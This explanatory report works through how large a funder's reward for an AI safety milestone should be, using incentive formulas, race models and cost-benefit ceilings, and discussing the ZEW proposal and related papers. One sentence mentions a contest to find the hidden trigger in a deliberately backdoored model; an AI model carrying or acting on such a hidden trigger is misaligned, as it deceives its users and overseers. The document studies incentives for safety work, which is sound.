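# How large to make the reward for each safety milestone in an AI development contract

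## What a safety milestone contract is and what its reward must do

A safety milestone contract is an agreement under which a funder promises an AI developer a fixed sum if the developer's system passes an agreed safety test. The funder might be a government agency or a foundation, and the developer might be a firm, a university or any other team. Governments and foundations have paid for results this way in other fields, including vaccines. In December 2024, three economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, proposed a programme of this kind for generative AI in the European Union. The funder must choose both the test and the sum, and a good test does not make up for a wrong sum. The developer will do only what it would have done anyway if the sum is too small, while too large a sum uses money that could have funded other safety work.

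Suppose a company's chatbot answers 10 per cent of factual questions wrongly. A public agency offers the company €20 million to produce, within two years, a model that gets no more than 5 per cent wrong on test questions the company has never seen, and that remains as useful as the old model for everyday work such as summarising and coding. If the new model meets both conditions, the agency pays the whole sum. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the company owes nothing. These figures are invented, but *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) uses factual correctness as an example of something the EU could reward.

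The *safety milestone* here is the 5 per cent error rate on the hidden test, and the *milestone reward* is the €20 million. The condition on usefulness is a *gate*, which means the funder pays no reward unless the model meets it, however safe the model is. Without a gate, the company could collect the reward by building a chatbot that makes no false statements because it never answers.

The questions stay hidden so that the company cannot train its model on them. This can be done even when the company wants to keep its model secret too. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran on a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unused prompts from an industry safety suite. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted prompts and the model's weights went into a sealed computing environment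 at Google. Only the institute could decrypt and grade the run.

*Pull funding* pays after the result, while *push funding* pays for the work beforehand. Several recent public commitments to AI safety are push funding. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners, offered researchers up to £1 million. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. With push funding, the funder bears the risk that the work produces nothing. Pull funding shifts that risk to the developer, who must also find the money for staff and chips until the reward is paid.

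A funder that pays for results usually does so because it can see little else. The agency in the example learns the error rate, but not whether the company put its best engineers on the problem or only gave it a few spare chips. Economists call this inability to observe effort *moral hazard*. The contract also has *limited liability*, which means that a developer who fails loses the reward but pays no fine. Because the agency cannot impose a fine, the payment terms can affect the company's effort only through the size of the reward.

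### Why pay for safety at all

Rehse, Valet and Walter argue that the public should pay AI developers, including some of the richest companies in the world, to make their own products safer, because the market gives them too little reason to do so. A developer captures much of the value when its model becomes more capable, but bears only a fraction of the harm the model does. Such harms include disinformation, easier access to details of biochemical weapons, and small errors that become large ones when hospitals or courts use a model widely. Most of the harm falls on people who are not party to the sale, so nobody pays the developer to prevent it.

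Competition between developers makes matters worse. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several laboratories that race for commercial leadership even though a catastrophe would hurt them all. Each gains from arriving earlier and considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Under a set of illustrative assumptions, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period of development, compared with 69 months under a common rule on the pace of research.

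The same model suggests that a safety reward can achieve only so much. Forcing every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, while the common rule on pace lowers it to 4.1 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario and does not estimate it, so only the comparison deserves any weight. A milestone reward pays for safety work but leaves the prize for speed unchanged, so a funder who values the reward as if it removed the whole danger will overpay.

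AI providers' customers already pay for some safety, too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. The firms suffer when the chatbot gives bad advice, so they spend on safety, and competition generally leads them to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider may spend too little, because it chooses its safety spending before bargaining over fees, and the fees return only part of what that spending was worth. The analysis covers everyday failures but not catastrophic ones.

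A funder should therefore pay for the gap between what the market supplies and what the public needs, which differs from hazard to hazard. False statements annoy paying customers, so a developer already has reason to reduce them, and the agency in the example may need to add little. Help with a biological weapon harms people who aren't the developer's customers, so the agency could need to pay most of the cost of preventing it.

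A separate argument for outside funding is that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, and its findings help rivals who paid for none of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the market is probably undersupplying such research, though the remedies it discusses are public grants and compulsory insurance. The argument shows that someone other than the developer should pay, but not whether they should pay before or after the result.

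The conditions in Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (2026) are more useful for that choice. Pull funding suits a problem when the funder knows the target, cannot tell who will reach it, and can easily check a solution. When the likely winner is obvious, Delaney would fund that team in advance. He also warns that some able teams are too poor or too risk-averse to work for years on the chance of a prize, and suggests mixing pull funding with advance funding.

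### The ZEW proposal

Rehse, Valet and Walter sort the possible policies into banning, taxing and rewarding. They count product liability as a tax because it makes an unsafe system more expensive to sell. They say the EU already bans and taxes through the AI Act and its liability rules, but its rewards go to AI adoption and general capability rather than to safety. They propose a Safe Generative AI Innovation Program to reward safety and complement the bans and taxes.

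The EU would define a series of milestones based on safety and other measures of performance, and set a reward for each in advance. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would receive its reward. Everyone else could still compete for the next one, and the payments would rise as the milestones grew more ambitious. Firms, universities and other institutions could enter, using any technology. A board of experts would advise on the milestones, the measures and the rewards.

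The proposal leaves open whether the EU would admit only institutions based in the EU and whether it would require winners to release their models as open source. Both conditions would affect the size of the reward. Under an open-source rule, the developer would give away something it could have sold, so the reward would have to cover that loss as well as the cost of the work. A location rule would reduce the number of competitors and might exclude the developers who could reach the milestone most cheaply. The proposal would allow such secondary aims only where they do not alter the incentives, a condition that is hard for either rule to meet.

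Rehse, Valet and Walter propose a ladder of milestones because of how AI capabilities were funded. Developers raised billions because they could show investors a predictable path to better models. Under the so-called scaling laws, a model usually improves with more parameters and more training data, though at a decreasing rate. No one has a comparable path for safety. Rehse, Valet and Walter hope that a series of paid steps would give developers a reason to look for one and then follow it. A funder who sets all the rewards at the start is betting that such a path exists, which is an empirical question.

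The proposal gives a rule for the size of the reward but no figure. The EU should pay enough to get developers working on safer models, but little more than that, so that it doesn't overspend or distort the market. Another passage describes the right level as one at which a "critical mass of developers" would seriously compete to be first. To find that level, the proposal recommends surveying developers with a method designed to encourage honest answers. If doubt remains, it recommends setting the reward on the high side, because it treats too little investment as the worse mistake. Whether that advice is sound depends on how much the result is worth and how much harm overpaying would do, and the proposal doesn't quantify either.

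The policy brief and the press release also differ on who gets paid. In the policy brief, only the first developer to reach a milestone receives the reward. In the press release, ZEW's *Safe Generative AI*, the money goes to "developers whose models reach a milestone", with no mention of being first. This may just be loose drafting, but the two versions would need quite different reward sizes.

No EU body is known to have adopted the plan. The most similar programme is a research call, the European Commission's *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster in Apply AI prioritised sectors*, which aims to strengthen Europe's developers and spread trustworthy generative AI in aerospace, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications. The Commission has planned close to €700 million for the wider GenAI4EU initiative. In January 2026 it announced a further call of €307.3 million for trustworthy AI and related technology,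 as The Next Web reported in *Europe’s €307 million AI funding call* (2026). EU spending on AI is therefore large enough that it could support milestone rewards, but the stated aims of these programmes are adoption, trustworthiness and autonomy, and none appears to set a price for a safety result.

### One developer or an open race

The opening example was a contract with a single company, while the ZEW programme is a race. A reward that is large enough for a single-company contract can be far too small for a race.

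Suppose the work on false statements costs a developer €10 million and gives it an even chance of reaching the milestone, and that without the work it has no chance. A developer that cares only about the average outcome will accept a contract of its own with a €20 million reward, since half of that covers the cost. Now suppose three such developers compete for one reward, working independently and equally likely to be first. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³), so each developer's chance of collecting the reward is a third of that, about 29 per cent. At €20 million, each would lose money on average. The reward has to rise to about €34 million before all three will enter.

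ZEW's press release describes a looser version that rewards every developer who reaches the milestone. The reward is then again €20 million per developer, but the funder may have to pay it three times.

| Arrangement | Reward needed | Chance that someone succeeds | Expected payment | Most the funder could owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, own contract | €20 million | 50% | €10 million | €20 million |
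| Three developers, first one wins | €34.3 million | 87.5% | €30 million | €34.3 million |
| Three developers, every success paid | €20 million each | 87.5% | €30 million | €60 million |

In both three-developer arrangements, the expected payment equals the total cost of the work, because the funder is in effect paying for three attempts. The two extra attempts raise the expected payment by €20 million and the chance of success by 37.5 percentage points. On these numbers, the race is better than a single attempt only if the funder values the milestone at more than about €53 million.

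In a real race, if one developer is well ahead, the others have little hope of finishing first and will stay out unless the reward is very large. The funder then pays the price of a race but gets, in effect, a single attempt. Competitors also share less and repeat one another's intermediate steps, as Delaney points out, so three competing attempts may yield less than three independent ones. But a funder who deals with only one developer must first pick the right one, and has no rival bid to compare with what that developer claims to need.

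### What fixes the figure

Proposals for large AI safety prizes multiplied in 2026, but most had no method for setting the amount. Delaney floats a grand prize of "perhaps billions" of dollars for solving alignment, the problem of making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, though he doubts that one big prize at the end is the best design. He also cites a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a deliberately compromised model. His post doesn't connect either sum to the cost of the work or the value of the result. His only calculation is that a funder whose investments grow quickly does better by paying later, perhaps by a factor of more than two. A reader replied that this holds only if the funder expects higher returns than the competitors do, since competitors also discount a distant prize.

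In October 2026, the non-profit SFC offered between $5 million and $20 million to get leading AI laboratories to help inspect one another's safety before deployment, under independent supervision. Yang (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that the investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a ratio of one to two with other donors. If the others give two dollars for each additional dollar of his, the maximum total is $20 million. The range reflects what donors will give, so the amount a laboratory would require to let a competitor's staff help inspect it could fall inside or outside that range.

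A defensible figure lies between a floor and a ceiling, and takes into account what the reward might distort and how reliable the test is. The floor is the least the developer would accept to do work that it would not otherwise do, which the developer knows much better than the funder does. The ceiling is what the result is worth to the people the funder acts for, and if it is below the floor, the funder should offer no contract. A large payment for fewer false statements can draw engineers away from hazards that no test covers, or tempt the company to give up any usefulness that the gate fails to measure. If a model that has not improved can pass the test by luck, or one that has improved can fail, the developer's effort has less effect on its chance of payment, so the same €20 million buys less effort.

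## The smallest reward that changes a developer's behaviour

A developer that has signed a milestone contract still decides how hard to work on the milestone. It may reach it with safety work it had already planned, and the funder, who sees only the result, will then pay for nothing new. So a reward can be large enough to persuade the developer to sign but too small to get any extra work. The minimum reward has to make the developer better off doing the extra work than not doing it.

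### The effort condition

Let c be the cost of the extra work, p₀ the chance of passing without it, p₁ the chance of passing with it, and R the reward. A developer that cares only about the average outcome expects p₁R − c if it does the work and p₀R if it doesn't. It does the work when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

R ≥ c / (p₁ − p₀).

The smallest sufficient reward is the cost of the extra work divided by how much the work raises the chance of passing. Suppose the work costs $60 million and raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.6. (These figures are invented, like the others in the worked examples below.) The increase is 0.4, so the reward must be at least $150 million. The chatbot company in the opening example had no chance of passing without the work, so the increase was equal to its chance of passing with the work.

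A reward equal to the cost of the work is too small to change the developer's behaviour. If the work costs $60 million and the funder offers $60 million, the developer collects $36 million on average by doing the work, which doesn't cover the cost, and $12 million by not doing it. Dividing the cost by the chance of success gives a reward of $100 million, which is still too small. The developer would break even on average by doing the work, but would gain $20 million on average by doing nothing extra, because it would still pass one time in five.

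The minimum reward is very sensitive to p₀, the developer's chance of passing without the extra work. If p₀ is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the minimum reward doubles to $300 million, though the work costs no more than before. Because AI models improve quickly, p₀ can rise between when the funder drafts the contract and when the developer signs it. Rewarding a milestone that developers are about to reach anyway is therefore expensive as well as pointless.

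### Why the developer keeps more than its cost

At $150 million the expected payment is $90 million (0.6 × 150), which is $30 million more than the work costs. This surplus, called the *rent*, equals p₀R, the payment the developer could expect without doing the work. The developer will not do the work if that would leave it with less.

The rent would disappear if the funder could fine a developer that failed, but limited liability rules this out. Suppose the funder could pay $120 million for a pass and charge $30 million for a fail. Passing would still be worth $150 million more than failing, so the developer would still do the work, but the expected payment would fall to exactly $60 million.

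*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) derives the same rule for a principal (the party who pays) that judges an agent's effort from how a system behaves over time. If the agent can be fined, the cheapest contract generally fines it when the system behaves as it would under low effort. If limited liability rules out fines, the agent gets nothing for a bad result. For a good result, it gets the extra cost of high effort divided by the increase in the probability of a good result that high effort brings, scaled up if the agent has to wait for the money. A developer that spends $60 million now, is paid in two years and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would need about $182 million, instead of the $150 million it would need without the delay.

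A refundable deposit can serve as a fine. If the developer puts down $30 million, loses it on a fail, and receives $150 million on a pass with the deposit included, the funder can cut the reward itself to $120 million. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) notes that limited liability usually reflects a principal with more money than the agent. That describes a government agency and a university group, but hardly a foundation and one of the largest AI companies. A funder dealing with a company of that size should at least ask for a deposit, since the company could afford one. The small team could not, so the funder has to leave it its rent.

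### The cheapest payment scheme in general

Real developers have more than two levels of effort to choose from, and many tests give a score instead of a pass or a fail. Economists have a general method for such cases. Holmström (1979) studied how pay should depend on observable results when effort is hidden. Grossman and Hart (1983) first find the cheapest payments that would induce each possible action, then choose the action that is worth the most after subtracting those payments. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) cites Innes (1990) on limited liability.

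When the agent cares only about average outcomes, the first half of the problem is a linear program, a type of calculation that computers solve routinely. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) sets it out. Let fⱼ(a) be the probability of result j under effort a, c(a) the cost of that effort, and tⱼ the payment for result j. To induce effort a, the funder chooses the payments that

minimise Σⱼ fⱼ(a) tⱼ

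subject to Σⱼ fⱼ(a) tⱼ − c(a) ≥ Σⱼ fⱼ(b) tⱼ − c(b) for every other level of effort b,

and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every result j.

The first line is the expected payment. The second requires that the chosen effort leave the developer at least as well off as any other, and the third is limited liability. With two levels of effort and a pass-or-fail test, the solution is a reward of c / (p₁ − p₀) for a pass and nothing for a fail.

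A third level of effort can substantially change the smallest reward that works. Suppose the developer could also do a quarter of the work, for $15 million, and raise its chance of passing to 0.4. At a reward of $150 million, the full programme leaves it $30 million on average after costs, but the cheaper option leaves it $45 million, so it chooses the cheaper option. The last $45 million of spending adds only 0.2 to the chance of passing, so the reward must rise to $225 million to make that spending worthwhile. A funder who considers only the cost and effect of the whole programme will miss this. Safety work is likely to have diminishing returns of this kind. Tsoy assumes, in line with scaling laws, that the costs of accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety data, so each further reduction takes more data than the last.

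No reward will induce certain levels of effort. According to *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022), a funder can induce an action only if no mixture of other actions produces the same chances of each result at a lower cost. For example, suppose a programme costs $40 million and gives a 0.3 chance of passing. Running the $60 million programme one time in four, and doing nothing otherwise, gives the same chance for $15 million on average. No reward for passing will therefore make the $40 million programme the developer's best choice, so a funder who wants that programme should pay for it in advance.

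The linear program also helps determine whether to pay a single lump sum. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows that with n levels of effort, at least one of the cheapest contracts has at most n − 1 positive payments, so with two levels the funder can attach all the money to one result. *Delegated Classification* (2023) studies clients who pay for a trained model according to its test score, and minimises the largest sum the client might owe rather than the average. With two levels of effort, the best contract under that objective is all-or-nothing, like a milestone reward.

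Those two aims can lead to different contracts. In the $60 million example with two levels of effort, suppose the test also shows whether the developer has reached a stricter standard. The developer reaches it with probability 0.3 if it does the work and 0.05 if it doesn't. A funder who pays only for the stricter standard must offer $240 million (60 / 0.25), but expects to pay $72 million, compared with $90 million for the ordinary standard, because a result that rarely happens by luck is better evidence of work. The developer still does the work, so it still reaches the ordinary standard six times in ten. A government that runs many contracts may prefer the lower average payment, while a foundation with $150 million can't afford the larger reward and has to pay for the ordinary standard.

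All of this depends on the work having a visible effect on the result. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues consider a client who buys code from an AI service but can't see which model wrote it. The client can compile the code as a free but rough check, or pay a human reviewer for a better one. In one of their examples, the work costs 1 and creates value of 2, but only an inspection costing another 1 can reveal whether anyone did it. The client therefore gains nothing from the contract, even though the work is worth more than it costs. A funder should count the cost of a good test along with the reward.

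### What the developer gains and gives up

Passing the test may be worth something to the developer apart from the reward. Customers may pay more for a safer model, for instance. If a pass brings the developer a commercial gain of v, the condition becomes

R ≥ c / (p₁ − p₀) − v.

With v at $40 million, the minimum reward in the two-effort example falls from $150 million to $110 million. If v is $150 million or more, the developer will do the work without a reward, so the funder should not offer one. v is subtracted from the reward rather than the cost because the developer receives it only if it passes. Subtracting it from the cost would give a reward of $50 million, which is far too low. A benefit that the developer gets from the work whether or not it passes, such as better testing tools, is subtracted from the cost.

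In Tsoy's model, the provider earns from safety only through negotiated fees, so v depends on both the provider's bargaining power and how much its clients dislike accidents.

The cost c has to include everything the developer gives up. Engineers and chips used for the milestone aren't available for the next product, and they can cost much less than that product would have earned. Delay is often the largest item. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a day in extra sales, half of it profit, and the safety work delays its release by a week. The developer loses $35 million in profit. Adding $25 million for staff and computing brings c to $60 million. If the release is late only because the chips were being used for safety work, the funder should count the delay or the value of the chips, but not both.

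The reward should be compared with the profit a developer loses by delaying its new model, not with its total revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, or about $190 million a day, so a $100 million reward equals about half a day's revenue. But OpenAI would keep selling its existing models while it did the safety work. It would lose only the profit the new model would have added, minus the profit on any sales that were merely postponed. If that loss is $5 million a day and the work raises the chance of winning the reward by 0.4, a $100 million reward gives the developer an expected gain of $40 million, enough to cover eight days' delay.

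The same sum could make a large difference to a small team. A university group with no product to delay might do the work for $4 million in salaries and rented computing. With the same additional chance of success, its minimum reward is $10 million, though it would need the $4 million up front. The formula doesn't include the developer's size. Large companies need large rewards because their people and chips could earn so much on other work.

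Gan estimates how long a laboratory is delayed when it moves computing power out of capability research. In his racing scenario, each laboratory spends half its computing power on this research, and AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Halving the research share delays that end point by only about four months, because a slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. By his formula, moving five percentage points of computing power out of research for the whole period would cause a delay of about 18 days, which at $5 million a day would cost $90 million. This figure only illustrates the method, because the scenario covers a whole era of development rather than one product cycle.

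Gan's model also suggests that lost sales are a small part of a leading laboratory's losses from delay. To explain why laboratories race as fast as he assumes, a laboratory must be willing to forgo a reduction of 8.3 percentage points in cumulative hazard, his measure of the total danger of catastrophe, to avoid a month's delay. Impatience and counting only its own share of the danger together account for only 0.75 points. He attributes the rest to the contest for leadership, but he fitted the strength of that contest to the assumed speed instead of measuring it. If he is roughly right, a contract that slows one laboratory must compensate it for lost position, while one that slows all of them equally can cost much less per laboratory.

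How much a developer loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do, and it can change during the contract. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance relative to a safety threshold. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but beyond a certain point both race. The reward needed to slow one of them down could rise sharply at that point.

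Human behaviour also provides some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more, but added to the chance that a winner would suffer a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the participants were individuals playing for stakes that were small compared with a company's. Still, a reward that is enough for a developer in the lead may not be enough once a rival has overtaken it.

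### When several developers compete for one reward

The earlier race between three developers follows a general rule. If n equal developers each pay C to enter, and at least one succeeds with probability P, each has a P/n chance of the reward and enters only if

R ≥ nC / P.

This condition assumes that a developer can't win without doing the work. If it might pass anyway, the reward must be larger. When each developer passes independently and those that pass are equally likely to be first, the reward needed to get all of them to do the work is nC/P multiplied by p₁ / (p₁ − p₀). In the running example that factor is 1.5.

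| Developers | Chance that someone succeeds | Each developer's chance of the reward | Reward that covers the cost | Reward that makes all of them work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | $100 million | $150 million |
| 2 | 84% | 42% | $143 million | $214 million |
| 3 | 94% | 31% | $192 million | $288 million |
| 5 | 99% | 20% | $303 million | $455 million |
| 10 | almost 100% | 10% | $600 million | $900 million |

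Each additional developer weakens the incentive for the others. Adding a second developer raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, but going from five to ten adds only about one point and nearly doubles the required reward.

A reward between the last two columns can still get some of the developers to work. With three developers and a reward of $200 million, one will do the work while the other two hope to get lucky. At $250 million, two will work. Getting even one to work takes about $184 million, compared with $150 million if it had a contract of its own, because an idle rival might happen to pass first. A funder who can't afford to pay for everyone's work may do better to limit the number of entrants.

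### Models of rewards in an AI race

These calculations treat each developer's costs and chances as given. Other papers examine how safety incentives change behaviour across a whole race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to dominate a field of AI. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first to finish takes a large prize, but a winner that skipped every precaution has some chance of losing everything. Over time, teams copy the strategies that have earned the most.

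If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams learn to be safe without incentives when that probability is above about 78 per cent. Below about 33 per cent, even the teams' combined payoff is higher when they skip precautions. Between about 33 and 78 per cent, the teams would do better if all were safe, but they learn to be unsafe.

The reward in this model is speed. A safe team can slow itself down to help another safe team go faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Suppose the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the receiver gains 3. The strategy of rewarding others then beats the unsafe strategy at risks above about 44 per cent, instead of 78 per cent. If the receiver gains no more than the giver loses, the reward doesn't lower this threshold. Safe teams that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so givers stay rare, even though they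 help safe conduct spread. An outside funder doesn't have this problem, because it isn't in the race.

In most of the dilemma zone, punishing unsafe teams works at least as well as rewarding safe ones. Rewards do better only when they are costly to give and their effect is much larger than their cost. Where the risk is low, however, effective punishment holds back development that the model treats as beneficial, while rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the level of risk is unknown. This will often be the case, because data on a technology's risks are scarce early in its development (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*). Where the risk is so high that teams would act safely anyway, rewards don't change any team's choice, and a reward of extra speed can only make safe teams faster.

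A developer that wins a cash reward can also spend it on chips and use them to develop AI faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a related problem, in which developers divide computing power between safety and performance and someone subsidises one developer's purchases. When better performance makes safety considerably harder to achieve, a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely because it intensifies the race. A very large subsidy puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A milestone reward differs from this subsidy because the developer must pass a safety test to get it, but the result is still a reason not to assume that half the necessary reward would produce half the safety benefit.

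None of these models can supply a figure for a contract. Han and colleagues allow only fully safe or fully unsafe strategies in their main analysis, and give all teams with the same strategy the same speed. They also let a disaster ruin only the team that took the risk, whereas a public reward is meant to prevent harm to everybody else. They report that adding teams that copy their rival's last move makes no difference, but Fernández Domingos and Han found that their participants responded strongly to a rival's last move. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race, which actual AI development need not be.

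*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) comes closer to a rule for the amount, though the payments in its model go to private regulators that inspect AI companies. A regulator can invest in good detection methods or save the money, and companies see which it has done before deciding whether to be safe. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a regulator that invests earns nothing, because companies behave safely when they know it can catch them. Larger bounties don't help, because investing never improves the regulator's chance of being paid.

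Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator a sum g and taking it back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct. A good regulator deters such conduct and keeps the money. A poor one faces two unsafe companies and keeps the money only if it catches both, which happens with probability p², where p is its chance of catching each. The payment must therefore exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator divided by 1 − p². This is the effort condition again, the cost of the work divided by the additional chance of being paid.

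If poor regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost, which is 1 in the model. Bova and colleagues use 1.2 so that regulators learn faster, but some still don't invest. At much higher payments, regulators keep investing where strict oversight does more harm than good, and expected welfare falls. The larger payment can still be worth it where unsafe AI does great harm to outsiders.

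## The largest reward worth paying, and choosing when costs are uncertain

A funder who knows a developer's minimum reward still has to decide whether the result is worth that much. Let V be the value to the public of reaching the milestone, and k the cost to the public of each dollar the funder pays. A contract that gets the developer to do the extra work raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, which is worth (p₁ − p₀)V. The funder pays R whenever the developer passes, so the expected cost is kp₁R. The contract is worth offering only if

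R ≤ (p₁ − p₀)V / (kp₁).

The developer in the last section could raise its chance of reaching the milestone from 0.2 to 0.6 by spending $60 million, and its minimum reward was $150 million. If the milestone is worth $600 million and each dollar paid costs the public $1.30, the largest reward worth paying is about $308 million. The best reward is still $150 million, because anything above that adds to the developer's profit without changing what it does.

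### Progress that would have come anyway

With a reward of $150 million, the funder expects to pay $90 million but raises the chance of success by only 0.4, because the developer would sometimes have passed without the reward. Each additional success therefore costs $225 million, well above the reward.

If the developer's chance of reaching the milestone without the work is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the largest reward worth paying halves to $154 million. That is well below the minimum reward of $300 million, so no reward is worth offering. If the work doesn't raise the developer's chance at all, the largest reward worth paying is zero, no matter how valuable the milestone is.

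The *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992) from the White House budget office, OMB, tell analysts to count only the gains a policy adds, and to take particular care with subsidies for things people would have done without them. To estimate what a company would achieve without a milestone reward, the funder can start with the trend in existing safety test scores. Suppose chatbots' error rates have been falling by a fifth each year. At that rate, a company at 10 per cent today would reach 6.4 per cent in two years and 5 per cent in just over three. A 5 per cent milestone with a two-year deadline requires faster progress than the trend, while the same milestone with a four-year deadline probably doesn't.

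The largest reward worth paying also depends on what companies have already promised to do. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties. A funder who assumes the companies will keep these promises should not pay for the same work, but one who doubts it can count some of that work as happening only because of the reward.

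### What a dollar of public money costs

Taxes cost the public more than they raise, because people change what they do to avoid them, for instance by working less. Economists call the full cost of raising one more euro the marginal cost of public funds. Progress Ireland's *When is public spending worth it?* gives an estimate of €1.35 for Ireland and a commonly used figure of 1.26 for the UK. Another method, which counts many more taxes and the benefits people lose as they earn more, gives 1.75 for Ireland and about 2.0 for the UK. The post questions these higher figures because the method converts every tax into an equivalent income tax.

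Not everyone accepts that k should be above 1. *Should CBA's include a correction for the marginal excess burden of taxation?*, from CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, recommends assuming that the benefits of redistribution roughly offset the harm taxes do, which makes k equal to 1. A tax on something harmful, such as pollution, can bring k below 1. Raising k from 1 to 2 lowers the ceiling in the running example from $400 million to $200 million.

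A foundation raises no taxes, but it gives up whatever else it could have funded. If its next-best grant would produce three dollars of public benefit per dollar spent, its k is 3 and its ceiling is $133 million, which is less than the developer's minimum.

### Grants, rules and liability

If a grant or a rule could also achieve the same result for less than V, the funder should use that lower cost in place of V when setting the ceiling, because it shouldn't pay more for the result than it would cost to get another way.

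Suppose the funder instead gave the developer a $60 million grant for the extra work. If the developer were certain to do it, each additional success would cost $150 million, compared with $225 million under the reward. But the funder can't see whether the developer used the money for extra work or for something it had already planned. The grant is cheaper per additional success only if the chance that it leads to the extra work is more than two in three. A funder who can inspect the work closely may be that confident. Moral hazard therefore matters a lot in choosing between push funding (grants) and pull funding (rewards).

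A rule requiring the developer to do the same work costs the budget little beyond enforcement, though the developer and its customers bear the $60 million. Rules suit work that regulators can describe in advance. When nobody yet knows how to reach a target, a reward is more suitable, because a rule would either keep products off the market or go unenforced. Liability can lower the minimum reward a developer needs, because avoiding damages claims gives it a financial reason to pass, just as a commercial gain would.

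Rehse, Valet and Walter favour a mix of bans, taxes and rewards because it doesn't rely on any one of them working. They don't compare what each would achieve for the same money, and such a comparison would have to account for how rivals respond. In Gan's racing model, when one laboratory slows down, the others also slow down, but by less. A contract that delays one developer therefore improves safety less than the delay alone would suggest.

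### Putting a value on a milestone

For everyday failures, the funder can value a milestone by multiplying the number of failures it would prevent by the average cost of each. Suppose people rely on 200 million of a chatbot's answers a year. Cutting its error rate from 10 to 5 per cent prevents 10 million errors a year. If each error costs $20 on average and the model stays in service for three years, the milestone is worth $600 million. The $20 is the least reliable of these figures. At $5 an error, the milestone is worth $150 million, the ceiling on the reward drops to $77 million, and the contract is no longer worth offering.

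To value preventing a catastrophe, economists multiply the reduction in the risk of death by the value governments place on a life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses $10 million, a typical figure in US safety policy. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. At that rate, a milestone is worth $600 million if it cuts the chance of everyone in the United States dying by about one in 5.7 million.

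Nobody can measure a change that small, and the starting risk is in dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 25 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) takes 1 per cent as consistent with the low estimates of the AI scientist Yann LeCun. If the starting risk is 1 to 25 per cent and a milestone removes between a millionth and a thousandth of it, the milestone's value to Americans alone is between $34 million and $850 billion.

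Models of total spending do little to narrow down the largest reward worth paying. Growiec and Prettner find that society should give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid even a 1 per cent risk. But this is the amount worth giving up for complete safety, which no milestone provides.

Jones models spending to reduce the risk of extinction. His baseline assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction, half of which can be removed. Spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, and in a third of them it is zero.

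These percentages look too high on Jones's own inputs. He values eliminating all the removable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent. The March 2025 draft appears to weigh ten years of spending against the loss of one year's consumption. When all ten years are counted, the baseline case gives no spending, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. A funder can still use his value per life, but shouldn't justify a reward by citing the large shares of GDP.

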